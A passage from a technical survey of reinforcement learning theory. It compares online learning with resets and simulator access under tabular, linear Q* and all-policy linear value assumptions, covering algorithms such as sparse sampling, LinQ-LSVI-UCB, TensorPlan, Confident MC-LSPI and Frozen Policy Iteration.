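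Resets make a more definite difference, even in a small table, when the goal includes good behaviour in states that the learner rarely reaches. Suppose even the best route reaches some state only once in a million episodes. An online learner can ignore that state and still be within ε of the best, but its policy may behave badly if someone later starts the system there or an accident puts it there. To collect 8,000 draws of each of the 10 actions in that state, an online learner has to reach it 80,000 times, which takes about 80 billion episodes. With a local simulator, the learner needs about a million episodes to reach the state once, and can then save that state and take all 80,000 draws from it.

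The generative method is also much simpler. It has no bonuses to tune, its samples are independent, and many machines can draw them at once because the list of queries is fixed in advance. It plans once, while UCB-VI plans after every episode, which is 80 million times in the example. A local simulator offers only part of this convenience, because the learner has to reach a state before it can draw samples from it.

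### Occasional queries to a generative model

*A Bit of Freedom Goes a Long Way* (Ambainis, Doriguello and Lim, 2025) studies a learner that mostly acts online in a real system but can occasionally query a simulator at any state and action. The learner uses these queries to compute a near-optimal policy directly, and then plays it. This replaces optimism, and also posterior sampling, in which a learner draws a plausible model at random and acts as if it were true. The paper reports better regret bounds than earlier work.

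Regret measures the reward lost while learning, so these results do not contradict the minimax bounds on samples. A learner that gets its information from a simulator has less need to try doubtful actions on the real system, but it still needs as many samples to find an ε-optimal policy. Occasional queries are therefore attractive when mistakes on the real system have serious consequences. The largest improvement that Ambainis and colleagues report requires a quantum computer that can run the simulator on many inputs in superposition. Regret over T time steps then grows as a power of log T, compared with √T for classical algorithms.

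### Huge state spaces with no known structure

All the bounds so far grow with S, so they are useless when the states are camera images or board positions. Li points out that a learner may never see the same state twice in such problems, so bonuses based on visit counts don't help either.

With a local simulator, there is a method whose cost does not depend on the number of states at all. Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng published it in 2002 under the name *sparse sampling*. It chooses one action for the current state by building a tree of possible futures. In the castle game, the player would do the following:

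1. Save the game at the gate. Try each move C times from this save, and save every room that results.
2. From each of those rooms, again try each move C times and save the results. Continue until the last move.
3. Work backwards. The value of a move is its reward plus the average value of the C rooms it led to, and the value of a room is that of its best move.
4. Play the move with the highest value at the gate, then build a new tree from the next room.

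Kearns and his co-authors assumed a generative model, but local access is enough because their method queries only the current state and states that the simulator has just produced. The resulting policy needs the simulator for every decision, so it cannot run without it.

With A actions, each state in the tree leads to A · C others, so a tree of H steps takes

AC + (AC)² + … + (AC)^H

transitions. For 10 actions, C = 10 and H = 4, this is 100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000 + 100,000,000 = 101,010,100. The number is the same whether the game has a thousand states or more than anyone could list. With 20 steps instead of 4, the tree takes about 10^40 transitions. Even this is optimistic, because C also has to grow with the horizon to stop the errors of successive steps from adding up.

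On short horizons, sparse sampling can solve problems that an online player cannot. In one two-move game, the right door always gives 0.6 points, and the left door opens on a new scene every time, with two buttons. In one version of the game, exactly one button in each scene gives a point. In the other version, both buttons give a point in half of the scenes and neither does in the rest. An online player can press only one button per scene and wins half the time in both versions, so they can't tell the versions apart however many episodes they play. A player who can reload the scene and press the other button can tell which version it is after one scene. In the first version, this player can also win the full point every time by testing both buttons before choosing. Without the simulator, the left door gives only 0.5 points on average in either version, because nothing learned in earlier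 scenes helps with a new one.

Resets alone are not enough over long horizons. Suppose a learner chooses among 10 moves at each of 20 steps, and every sequence of moves leads to its own final state. Only one of the 10^20 final states has a reward, and nothing along the way indicates which one. Even with a generative model, the learner has to check about half of them on average to find it. Saving intermediate states lets the learner avoid replaying early moves, which reduces a full search from 20 · 10^20 transitions to about 1.1 · 10^20, a factor of 18, but that is still too many to run.

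In the hidden path of tokens, by contrast, repeated draws from a prefix revealed the right next token. For a large saving over a long horizon, the learner must be able to return to a state, and the environment must have structure that makes what it learns there useful for choosing earlier actions or for acting in unseen states.

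## Linear optimal values with a clear best action: an exponential saving

A linear formula for values is the simplest structure that lets a learner apply what it finds in one state to states it has never seen. In the linear Q\* problem, the optimal values are weighted sums of d known features, written φ(x, a):

Q\*_h(x, a) = φ(x, a) · θ_h.

Here θ_h is the list of unknown weights for step h, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A learner that has found the weights can pick the best action in any state without further simulator access.

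The learner has H · d unknown weights to estimate. At the last step, this is ordinary regression, because Q\* is the expected reward. At an earlier step, Q\* also includes the rewards from acting optimally afterwards, and the learner can sample those only if it already acts optimally at all later steps. It therefore has to work backwards from the last step. A small error in the later weights can lead to wrong actions, which distort the data for the earlier weights.

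A suboptimality gap stops errors from spreading in this way. If the gap is 0.1 and every estimate at a step is less than 0.05 from the true value, the action with the highest estimate is the best one. When the estimates are this accurate at all later steps, the total reward of a rollout is an unbiased sample of Q\*.

The gap makes efficient learning possible only with some kinds of access. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that without a gap, even a generative model is not enough. Wang and colleagues proved that online access is not enough even with a gap. They also report a 2019 result by Simon Du and co-authors that a gap and a generative model together are enough.

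| | Generative model | Online access |
|---|---|---|
| No gap | Exponential (Weisz and colleagues) | Exponential (Weisz and colleagues) |
| Constant gap | Polynomial (Du and co-authors) | Exponential (Wang and colleagues) |

"Exponential" means that some environments require a number of samples exponential in the smaller of d and H. "Polynomial" means polynomial in d, H, 1/ε and 1/gap. The bottom row differs sharply from small tabular problems, where a generative model and online access need almost the same number of samples.

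Du's learner chooses a well-behaved set of feature vectors and samples each corresponding state-action pair many times. A learner with a local simulator can't sample arbitrary pairs, but Li and colleagues showed that it can still get a polynomial bound when there is a gap.

### The leaking graph

Wang and colleagues build their hard environment from unit vectors that are nearly perpendicular to one another. In d dimensions, at most d unit vectors can be exactly perpendicular. If inner products can be as large as 1/6 in absolute value, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result in geometry, gives about e^(d/288) vectors. For d = 5,000, this is about 35 million.

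Each vector v(a) has its own action a and its own live state, also labelled a. There is one dead end as well. One action, a\*, is secretly the best in every live state, and the learner starts in a random live state. For a learner in live state b, write

p(b, a) = v(b) · v(a) + 1/3,

which always lies between 1/6 and 1/2. Before the last level, the actions work as follows:

- An ordinary action a leads to live state a with probability p(b, a) and otherwise to the dead end. It costs p(b, a)/3.
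- The hidden action a\* always leads to the dead end but pays p(b, a\*).
- The action with the same label as the current state always leads to the dead end and pays 1/8.

Wang and colleagues call this a "leaking complete graph" because a learner can move from a live state to almost any other but may drop out at each step.

The costs make Q\* linear. After moving to state a, the learner does best by playing a\*, which is worth v(a) · v(a\*) + 1/3. An ordinary action is therefore worth

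−p(b, a)/3 + p(b, a) · (v(a) · v(a\*) + 1/3) = p(b, a) · (v(a) · v(a\*)).

The cost cancels the 1/3, leaving the known vector p(b, a) · v(a) multiplied by the hidden vector v(a\*). The known vector supplies the features, and the hidden vector supplies the weights. One extra feature covers both the dead end and the actions that match the current state.

The gap is 1/24. In most live states, a\* is worth at least 1/6, the matching action is worth 1/8, and an ordinary action is worth at most ½ · 1/6 = 1/12. In the live state labelled a\*, a\* is also the matching action, so it is worth 1/8, which is still 1/24 above the 1/12 bound on ordinary actions.

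At the last level, ordinary actions pay their Q\* value directly, so their rewards depend on the hidden vector.

### Why online learning takes so long

Take d = 5,000 and H = 50. The learner can get information about a\* only by playing it or by reaching the last level alive.

It survives each step with probability at most 1/2, so it reaches the last level at most once in 563 trillion episodes on average. Finding a\* is easier. Its reward is positive and ordinary actions have negative rewards, so one try is enough to recognise it. But searching 35 million actions takes about 17 million tries on average. An episode allows at most about 2 tries on average (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) before the dead end, so the search takes at least 8.7 million episodes.

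A learner that gives up can earn 1/8 by playing the matching action. If the vectors point in random directions, the optimal policy earns about 1/3 on average.

Doubling d squares the number of actions, and doubling H roughly squares the odds against survival, so the number of attempts needed by either route grows exponentially. Making every state easy to reach does not help either. Wang and colleagues describe a variant in which a\* leads to a special state from which the learner can reach all others, but the learner would have to find a\* first to benefit.

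The construction needs an enormous number of actions, and Wang and colleagues left open whether a similar bound holds when that number is polynomial in d and H. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, published later in 2021, presents such a bound as likely but does not prove it.

Some linear problems with a gap don't require resets. Wang and colleagues cite an online algorithm that needs only polynomially many samples when transitions are nearly deterministic. They also give one for environments where a policy's losses are spread fairly evenly over the states it visits. In the leaking graph, by contrast, some policies' losses are concentrated in the few episodes that reach late levels.

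### Solving the leaking graph with saves

With a local simulator, the learner can solve the same environment in two stages.

1. **Reach the last level.** Play ordinary actions, saving after each success and reloading after each failure. Each level takes 1/p tries on average, which is between 2 and 6, so 49 levels take between 98 and 294 transitions.
2. **Solve for the hidden vector.** In the live state b at the last level, play an ordinary action a and record the reward r. Since r = p(b, a) · (v(a) · v(a\*)) and p(b, a) is known, dividing gives one linear equation for the 5,000 entries of v(a\*). Reload and repeat with other actions until there are 5,000 independent equations, then solve them. The action with this vector is a\*.

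The total is at most about 5,300 transitions on average. The online search takes about 17 million, not counting time in the dead end, so resets reduce the number of transitions by a factor of more than 3,000.

These rewards have no noise, so a learner could probably stop much sooner by comparing its first few readings with all 35 million candidates. Solving the 5,000 equations avoids that search. With noisy rewards, the learner could average repeated draws of each reward.

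This solution relies on knowing how the environment works. Here, the same hidden vector determines the values at every step, and the last level is the obvious place to take measurements. In general, each step has its own weights, and the learner has to find out where it needs more data.

### LinQ-LSVI-UCB

Li and colleagues adapted LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds), an online algorithm for linear MDPs. Their version, LinQ-LSVI-UCB, adds a rule for when to return to an earlier state. It only needs to save states from the current episode.

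Like UCB-VI, the algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty to each value estimate. Its bonus depends not on visit counts but on how well past data cover the features of a state and action. For each step, the algorithm keeps a matrix Λ, which is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the data used so far. The bonus is

b(x, a) = β · √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), with β = c · √(d H⁴ log(KH/δ)).

Here c is a constant of at least 8, K is the number of paths, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. If every state-action pair had its own feature, the bonus after n visits would be β/√(n + 1), much like a count-based bonus.

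An episode proceeds as follows:

1. Play to step H, always choosing the action with the highest optimistic estimate, φ · θ + b, capped at H.
2. Refit the weights for step H, then work backwards. The target for step h is the reward plus the estimated value, without a bonus, of the action that the learner took at step h + 1.
3. Before using a path to refit step h, check the bonus that the action at step h + 1 had when the learner chose it. If it was below half the gap, continue.
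4. Otherwise, reload the state at step h + 1, play a new path from there with the updated weights, and go back to step 2. The episode ends when every check has passed.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a three-step episode. After the first path, the learner reloads the state at step 3 twice and then the state at step 2 once. The four paths use 3 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 7 transitions.

The threshold of half the gap ensures that the chosen action is optimal. With high probability, every optimistic estimate lies between Q\* and Q\* + 2b. The chosen action has the highest estimate, which is at least V\*, so its true value is at least V\* − 2b. If b is less than half the gap, this value is less than one gap below V\*, so the action must be optimal. The data for step h therefore come from paths on which the learner acted optimally after that step. An online learner that reaches an unfamiliar state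 can't stay there until it knows which action is best.

Each failed check means that a bonus was at least half the gap. At any one step, the squares of the bonuses add up to at most c²d²H⁴ log²(KH/δ), because every visit makes similar features less uncertain. Dividing by the square of half the gap and adding up over the steps gives

number of revisits ≤ 4c²d²H⁵ log²(KH/δ) / gap².

The target error ε does not appear in this bound. A more accurate policy requires more episodes, but the limit on revisits grows only logarithmically. In a long run, nearly all the data come from ordinary online play.

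The average shortfall per episode is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of transitions T satisfies

T ≥ 64c²d²H⁷ log²(HT/δ) / ε²

and the number of episodes is at least 4c²d²H⁵ log²(HT/δ) / gap². Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions.

At realistic sizes, these bounds are too large to be useful. In the leaking graph with d = 5,000 and H = 50, the bound on revisits is about 4.5 · 10^18 even without constants and logarithms, while trying every action takes only 35 million transitions. But doubling both d and H multiplies the bound on revisits by 128 and squares the number of actions. The theorem shows which method needs fewer samples as problems grow, and actual runs may need far fewer than the bound.

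The computing time does depend on the number of actions A, because the learner compares all of them at every step. It is of order d² · A · T, ignoring logarithms. The algorithm needs the gap as an input. If the user sets it too high, checks can pass while the learner is still choosing wrong actions. Setting it too low is safe, but halving it quadruples the bound on revisits.

### When there is no gap

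In the hard environment of Weisz and colleagues, the best action at the first step is better than the others by at least 1/4, but this gap shrinks by a constant factor at each later step. If it halves each time, it is less than 10^−15 after 50 steps. Rewards at the last step are random, so the learner has to detect a payoff that occurs less than once in 10^15 draws. The learner can save a state at the last step and draw from it as often as it wants, but detecting the payoff would take far too many draws.

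Playing the hidden best action would reveal it, but there are again exponentially many actions. Without either piece of information, no learner can find a near-optimal policy. The result holds even with a generative model, so it also applies to a local simulator.

Weisz and colleagues also analysed plain least-squares value iteration, which fits the weights backwards from the final step and doesn't rely on a gap. It needs about H⁵d^(H+1)/ε² queries, ignoring logarithms, because errors can multiply at each step. The method is practical only for very short horizons.

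The problem is hard only when rewards are random. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* notes that if both transitions and rewards are deterministic, the problem is easy for any number of actions, because any rollout that gives the learner new information reduces the number of unknown weights by at least one.

The same paper shows that about min(d^¼, H^½) actions, rather than exponentially many, are enough to make the problem exponentially hard, even with a generative model. For d = 10,000 and H = 100, this is about ten actions, ignoring constants. The learner has to guess a hidden corner of a high-dimensional cube, building up each guess over many steps. Breaking one large choice into a series of small ones therefore does not make the problem easy in general.

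### Very few actions: TensorPlan

With a small, fixed number of actions, a local simulator can be enough without any gap. Weisz, Amortila and colleagues (2021), in *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability*, assume that V\*, rather than Q\*, is linear in known features of the state. Their algorithm, TensorPlan, makes guesses and checks them:

1. From all the weight vectors not yet ruled out, take the one that predicts the highest value at the start.
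2. Play from the start. In each state, try every action many times from a save and look for one that satisfies the Bellman equation, meaning that the predicted value equals the expected reward plus the expected prediction for the next state. Follow that action.
3. If no action satisfies the equation, these weights do not describe the value of any deterministic policy. Rule out every weight vector that fails in this state and guess again.
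4. If enough rollouts pass, accept the guess. The rewards along them must add up, on average, to the predicted value, which was the highest still possible.

For a single action, the Bellman equation is linear in the weights. At least one of A actions satisfies its equation exactly when the product of A linear expressions is zero. This condition is linear in (d + 1)^A products of weights, though not in the weights themselves. Without noise, each failed guess adds an independent linear equation in these products, so there can be at most (d + 1)^A failures. With d = 20, this bound is 441 for two actions and about 1.7 · 10^13 for ten.

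TensorPlan's policy also needs the simulator to choose actions. V\* gives the value of a state but does not rank the actions, so the learner has to try each one from a saved copy of the current state before every decision.

The follow-up paper extended the method to linear Q\* with deterministic transitions and random rewards. It left open whether polynomially many queries are enough when the transitions are also random and the number of actions is fixed.

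Needing few queries does not guarantee fast computation. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, cite later proofs that learning with linear optimal values can take exponential computing time under standard conjectures. Karimi and Tan prove that the problem remains NP-hard with a generative model even if the values of every policy in a family of greedy policies are linear. LinQ-LSVI-UCB runs in polynomial time when the gap is large, so if those conjectures hold, hard cases of the linear Q\* problem must have small gaps.

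### A few answers from an expert

In the leaking graph, one question to someone who knows the best action would end the search. *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (Amortila, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) studies how much such help is worth in general. The learner can ask an expert which action to take in the current state. The expert need not be optimal, but its policy's values must be linear in known state features. The learner aims to do nearly as well as the expert.

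DELPHI follows the same procedure as TensorPlan until a guess fails, then asks the expert for an action. Since the true weights must satisfy the Bellman equation for that action, the answer gives one linear equation instead of a product of A expressions. Without noise, at most d + 1 guesses can fail. With 20 features and ten actions, this reduces the limit from 1.7 · 10^13 failures to 21.

With noise, DELPHI needs on the order of d · log(B/ε) expert answers, where B bounds the length of the weight vector. This number does not depend on the horizon H, whereas earlier methods of learning from an expert needed at least on the order of H answers. DELPHI must also sample about d²H⁵AB⁴/ε⁴ transitions itself, ignoring logarithms. It needs only a very limited reset, which returns the learner to the state it has just left.

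Amortila and colleagues prove that any learner with a polynomial exploration budget needs at least about √d expert answers. Expert help is therefore most attractive when a person can judge individual states but cannot label whole episodes. As with TensorPlan, the resulting policy needs resets to choose its actions.

### Detecting a false assumption

LinQ-LSVI-UCB can run normally when its assumptions are false, because its bonuses depend only on the features it has seen. The bonuses shrink and the revisits stop even if Q\* is far from linear. To detect this, a user has to compare the predicted values with actual rewards.

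Linearity is easiest to test at the last step because no later actions affect the result. The user can fit the weights to the average rewards of some saved state-action pairs and predict the rewards of others. If the errors stay large as the number of draws grows, the features are inadequate. At earlier steps, the user can reload a state, play the learned policy to the end many times, and compare the average total reward with the prediction. Once the bonuses are below half the gap, the two should differ by less than half the gap, apart from sampling noise. A larger difference means linearity has failed or the assumed gap is too large.

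TensorPlan offers a more direct test. If it rules out every weight vector, no deterministic policy has values that are linear in the features, provided the estimates are accurate and the weight limit is high enough.

To test the gap, the user can reload a state, try each action, and continue with the best policy available. Exact ties don't matter, because the gap is the distance from the best actions to the next best. Near-ties are a problem because they make the gap small, and they are hard to detect. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, detecting a difference of 0.01 can take about 20,000 rollouts per action. The gap is also a minimum over all states, so a sample of states can show that it is smaller than assumed but can't confirm that it is large enough. In a driving simulator, steering by 2.0 or 2.1 degrees usually leads to almost the same result, so a constant gap is implausible when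 the actions are finely spaced.

Small departures from linearity can weaken TensorPlan's guarantee considerably. If the best linear fit to V\* is off by η, the guaranteed error grows with η^(1/A). With four actions and η = 0.001, this factor is 0.18, and the bound multiplies it by a polynomial in d and H. When near-ties between actions are common, one can instead assume that every policy's values are linear, which removes the need for a gap.

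## Linear values for every policy: building a set of saved states

With a linear Q\*, a total reward is a useful sample only if the learner acts optimally after the first action, which is why LinQ-LSVI-UCB depends on a gap. A stronger assumption removes this difficulty. Suppose that the action values of every policy π, good or bad, are weighted sums of the same d known features:

Q^π(x, a) = φ(x, a) · θ^π.

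The weights θ^π differ between policies, and the learner knows none of them in advance. The total reward under any policy is now an unbiased sample of a linear function. The learner can therefore use policy iteration, in which it evaluates a mediocre policy, improves it, and evaluates the result.

To find a policy's weights, the learner needs value estimates for state-action pairs whose features point in enough different directions. Earlier methods for a generative model choose these pairs from a complete list of states and actions, so their computing time grows with the number of states. In 2021, Yin and colleagues showed that a learner with a local simulator can collect suitable pairs, which they call a core set, as it explores.

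### Testing whether a new pair is covered

The test uses a matrix Λ like the one in LinQ-LSVI-UCB, here λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the saved pairs. The small number λ is the regulariser. A new pair with feature φ gets the score

φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ.

If the score is above a threshold τ, the learner saves the pair. Otherwise the core set already covers it.

Here is the test in two dimensions, with λ = 0.1 and τ = 1:

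1. The first feature is (1, 0). Nothing is in the core set yet, so the score is 1/0.1 = 10, and the learner saves the pair.
2. The next feature is (0.6, 0.8). Λ now has 1.1 and 0.1 on its diagonal, so the score is 0.36/1.1 + 0.64/0.1 ≈ 6.7. The learner saves this pair too.
3. The third feature is (0.8, 0.6). Λ now has rows (1.46, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.74), and the score is 0.63. The core set covers this pair.

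The third feature equals 0.35 times the first plus 0.75 times the second, so under any policy its value is the same combination of the two saved values. The squares of 0.35 and 0.75 add to 0.685, which is close to the score (the regulariser accounts for the difference). A low score thus means noise in the saved estimates has little effect on the prediction.

The feature (0.8, −0.6) is also a combination of the two saved ones, but with multipliers of 1.25 and −0.75, which would amplify the noise. The score is 1.7, so the learner saves this pair even though the first two features already span the plane.

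The order of arrival also affects what the learner saves. If (0.8, 0.6) had come second, it would have scored 4.2, and (0.6, 0.8) would then have scored 1.4, so the learner would have saved all three.

The core set cannot grow for long. Saving a pair with score s multiplies the determinant of Λ by 1 + s, so with a threshold of 1 the determinant more than doubles each time. In the example it rises from 0.01 to 0.11 and then to 0.85. Features have length at most 1, which limits how large the determinant can get. Yin and colleagues use the bound

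size ≤ e/(e − 1) · (1 + τ)/τ · d · [ln(1 + 1/τ) + ln(1 + 1/λ)].

This gives at most 19 pairs for the example and at most 195 with 20 features, regardless of the number of states. A much smaller regulariser of 10⁻¹¹ raises the 20-feature limit only to about 1,650.

*Efficient Planning in Large MDPs with Weak Linear Function Approximation* (Shariff and Szepesvári, 2020) uses a stricter definition of coverage. It assumes the planner is given a set of core states, and that the features of every other state are weighted averages of theirs. The planner then needs only V\* to be close to linear, and it runs in polynomial time even with many actions. But finding the core set generally requires checking every state, and the smallest set can contain all of them. For example, if each state's feature is a different point on a circle, no point is a weighted average of the others. The test of Yin and colleagues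 allows some extrapolation, so a small core set is always enough.

### Confident Monte Carlo LSPI

Yin and colleagues use the test in an algorithm called Confident MC-LSPI. MC stands for Monte Carlo, which means that the learner estimates values by averaging rollouts, and LSPI stands for least-squares policy iteration. Rewards are discounted, with an effective horizon of H = 1/(1 − γ) steps.

1. Score every action in the starting state and save the uncovered pairs. Choose any policy to begin with.
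2. For each saved pair, reload the state, take the saved action and follow the current policy. Repeat this many times and average the total rewards.
3. In every state along these rollouts, score all the actions. If one of them is uncovered, save that pair and restart policy iteration from the initial policy with the larger core set.
4. If all the rollouts finish without meeting an uncovered pair, fit the weights to the averages by regularised least squares.
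5. Switch to the policy that takes the action with the highest predicted value in each state, and return to step 2. Stop after a fixed number of rounds.

The learner scores actions from their features, without trying them, so the number of queries does not depend on the number of actions, although the computing time does. The final policy is a single list of d weights and needs no simulator.

Each restart adds a pair to the core set, so the bound on its size also limits the number of restarts. When the values are exactly linear, the learner finds an ε-optimal policy for the starting state with about

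d³H⁸/ε²

queries, ignoring constants and logarithms. For d = 20, γ = 0.95 (so H = 20) and ε = 1, which is 5% of the largest possible total, this is 2 · 10^14. Like the bounds for LinQ-LSVI-UCB, this is far too large to use as a setting.

The predictions may be wrong in states that the core set does not cover, and the learner never examines most of the environment. Yin and colleagues handle this by comparing the learner with an imaginary one that runs the same algorithm but knows the exact values of all uncovered pairs. Standard results guarantee that the imaginary learner finds a good policy. After the last restart, the real learner's rollouts include no uncovered pairs, so with high probability both learners act identically from the starting state. The real learner's policy is therefore equally good from that state, though it may be poor in states that it does not reach.

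### Changing the policy only when confident

Features rarely fit the values of every policy exactly. Let η be the largest error of the best linear fit over all policies, states and actions. Confident MC-LSPI then has a shortfall of up to about η√d · H². With d = 100 features, H = 20 and η = 0.01, this bound is 40. The largest possible total reward is 20, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case.

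One factor of H arises because policy iteration may switch to a worse action when an estimate is slightly too high. *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in q^π-realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and colleagues, 2022) removes this factor by making the learner switch less readily. If estimates may be off by ω, the learner changes its action in a state only when the new action's estimate exceeds the old one's by more than 2ω, which guarantees that the new action is better under the old policy. In the example, the bound on the shortfall drops from 40 to 2.

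The table compares their planner, CAPI-QPI-Plan, with earlier methods when the target accuracy matches η. MC-LSPI is a 2020 method by Lattimore and co-authors. Confident MC-Politex, also by Yin and colleagues, changes its policy gradually and finally picks one of its past policies at random.

| Method | Access | Queries | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-LSPI | Generative model | dH⁴/η² | η√d · H² |
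| Confident MC-LSPI | Local simulator | d²H⁴/η² | η√d · H² |
| Confident MC-Politex | Local simulator | dH⁵/η⁴ | η√d · H |
| CAPI-QPI-Plan | Local simulator | dH⁴/η² | η√d · H |

With exactly linear values, CAPI-QPI-Plan reaches a target error ε with about d²H⁶/ε² queries. In the earlier example, this lowers the bound from 2 · 10^14 to 2.6 · 10^10.

The planner's final policy has to use earlier policies to determine which action to keep, so it takes about dH times as much memory as a single list of weights and about d²H times as much computation per decision.

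Weisz and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any planner needs exponentially many queries to guarantee a shortfall much smaller than η√d · H. This holds even with a generative model, so better simulator access cannot make up for inadequate features.

### How online learning caught up

For several years, every known method with polynomial guarantees under this assumption alone used a simulator. Then Weisz, György and Szepesvári (2023) proved in *Online RL in Linearly q^π-Realizable MDPs Is as Easy as in Linear MDPs* that online access is enough. Their algorithm, SkippyEleanor, finds an ε-optimal policy within about H¹¹d⁷/ε² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

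The proof uses a close relation to linear MDPs, which online learners can already handle. Suppose two policies differ only in one state y, where one plays the best action and the other the worst. At a state-action pair one step earlier, their values differ by the probability of moving to y times the gap between the values of those two actions. Both policies' values are linear in the features, so this product is linear too. Dividing it by the gap shows that the probability is also linear, as in a linear MDP.

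The division fails if all the actions in y have the same value. Suppose the left door gives 1 point and leads to an empty room, while the right door gives nothing and leads to a room with 1 point. Every move from either room leads to the same hall. The two doors have equal values under every policy, so they may have identical features even though they lead to different rooms, which a linear MDP does not allow. But if the learner treats each door and the room behind it as one long step, both doors give 1 point and lead to the hall, so their identical features no longer conflict with a linear MDP.

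SkippyEleanor skips states in which the choice of action hardly matters, and treats the rest as a linear MDP. It is not told which states to skip, so it guesses, collects data, and checks whether its predictions fit. Each failed check narrows the range of possible weights, and there are at most d failures per step of the episode, up to logarithmic factors. But making the guesses requires solving a hard optimisation problem over all steps at once, and Weisz and colleagues know of no efficient way to do this.

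Mhammedi (2025), in *Sample and Oracle Efficient Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Linearly-Realizable Value Functions*, reduces the computation to the more familiar task of cost-sensitive classification, which means finding the rule with the lowest total cost on examples that give a cost for each action. The learner needs polynomially many episodes and polynomially many calls to an oracle that solves this task. Mhammedi shows that the oracle can be implemented efficiently when the number of features is a fixed constant. In general the task may be NP-hard, so the method does not settle whether computationally efficient online learning is possible.

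### Freezing the policy instead of measuring again

*Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) presents the first online algorithm for this assumption that is efficient in both samples and computation. The algorithm requires deterministic transitions but allows random starting states and rewards.

If the starting state were fixed as well, an online learner could imitate a local simulator by replaying its earlier actions, which would require at most H times as much interaction. With random starting states, it may never see the same state twice. Confident MC-LSPI can reload its saved pairs whenever the policy changes, but an online learner has only the total rewards it collected under old policies. Ke and colleagues explain that using these to evaluate a new policy can cause severe bias.

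Their solution is to make sure that the policy never changes in the states that matter for the recorded rewards:

1. In a state where some action is uncovered, play an uncovered action.
2. In a state where the data cover every action, play the action with the highest estimated value. Compute the estimates only from the data that existed when the state first became covered. Later data never change the choice, so the policy in this state is frozen.
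3. After the episode, find the last step at which the learner played an uncovered action. Record that pair with the total reward from there to the end, and discard the rest of the episode.

Suppose an episode has five steps and the learner plays uncovered actions at steps 1 and 3. It records the state-action pair from step 3 with the rewards from steps 3, 4 and 5. The states at steps 4 and 5 are frozen and transitions are deterministic, so every later policy would follow the same path from that pair, and the recorded total remains an unbiased sample of the pair's value. The learner discards the pair from step 1 because a later policy may act differently at step 3.

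Once a covered state freezes, the learner cannot use new data to improve its choice there. The loss is small because the estimates are already accurate by then. With exactly linear values, at most about d²H⁴/ε² episodes have a shortfall above ε, ignoring logarithmic factors.

A second version runs the procedure at several levels of accuracy and explores only actions that still look nearly optimal. Its regret over T episodes is of order √(d²H⁶T), so the average shortfall drops below ε after about d²H⁶/ε² episodes.

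Ke and colleagues tested the simpler version on two small balancing tasks, CartPole and InvertedPendulum, with five random seeds each. It did better than a variant that used all its data and never froze the policy. Many standard benchmarks meet or come close to meeting the requirement of deterministic transitions. Ke and colleagues note that in many of them, including the MuJoCo robot simulations, most of the randomness is in the starting state. Atari games are deterministic if the user turns off "sticky actions", a setting that randomly repeats the previous action.

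With random transitions, one rollout from a state-action pair may stay among frozen states by chance, while the next passes through states where the policy will still change. The recorded reward then no longer represents the value under later policies. Ke and colleagues left this case open, and *Frozen Policy Iteration for MDPs with Stochastic Transitions under Linear Qπ Realizability* (Xia, Qiu and Tong, April 2026) addresses it.

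The question still looks open. In November 2026, *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (Zheng, 2026) cited only SkippyEleanor and Mhammedi's method for online learning under this assumption.

Zheng gives an efficient method for random transitions when the data already exist. The learner receives complete episodes recorded from one unknown policy and cannot interact with the environment further. If no policy visits any set of state-action pairs more than C times as often as the recorded policy does, the learner needs only one regression per step of the episode, and both the number of episodes and the computing time are polynomial in C, d, H and 1/ε.

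Like SkippyEleanor, the method treats states differently according to whether the choice of action matters. Where the estimated values of the actions clearly differ, the learner replaces the rest of the recorded reward with a cautious estimate. In other states, it keeps following the recording. Efficient computation is therefore possible even with random transitions, provided the data cover every policy well. An online learner still has to collect such data, and in some environments C is very large for any single policy.

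### Linear values for only some policies

Karimi and Tan's hardness result shows that assuming linear values for only some family of policies can be insufficient, even though Confident MC-LSPI evaluates only the policies it produces. Each policy in their family picks the action with the highest score under a second set of features, φ′, which can differ from the features φ that describe its values. A learner that improves its policy using φ can therefore leave the family, and its new policy may not have linear values.

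The problem is NP-hard when ε is 0.05 or less, even with only two actions. Karimi and Tan prove this by encoding logical formulas as environments, so that a good policy gives a way to satisfy most of a formula's clauses.

A second result covers softmax policies, which choose actions at random but favour those with higher scores. Under a standard conjecture about randomised algorithms, learning with these policies takes time exponential in roughly the cube root of d. Both results concern only computing time, so they leave open how many samples a learner with unlimited computing power would need.

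### What resets still save

When every policy has linear values, resets mainly save computation. They do not save exponentially many samples, because SkippyEleanor needs only polynomially many without them. With random transitions, Confident MC-LSPI and CAPI-QPI-Plan run in polynomial time, while SkippyEleanor has no known efficient implementation.

Resets may also save many samples in practice. With d = H = 20 and ε = 1, SkippyEleanor's bound is about 2.6 · 10^23 steps, compared with 2.6 · 10^10 queries for CAPI-QPI-Plan. These are upper bounds for slightly different settings, so much of the difference may come from the proofs.

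Someone whose simulator has deterministic transitions can use Frozen Policy Iteration and has less reason to build save and reload functions. There is also less reason to build them if the environment is a linear MDP, because LSVI-UCB learns efficiently online there.

### How inadequate features show up

Like the bonuses in LinQ-LSVI-UCB, the core set can't be used to detect inadequate features. The regression may fit its data almost perfectly even when the features are inadequate. For instance, with two features and two saved pairs, for any two values there is a choice of weights that matches both.

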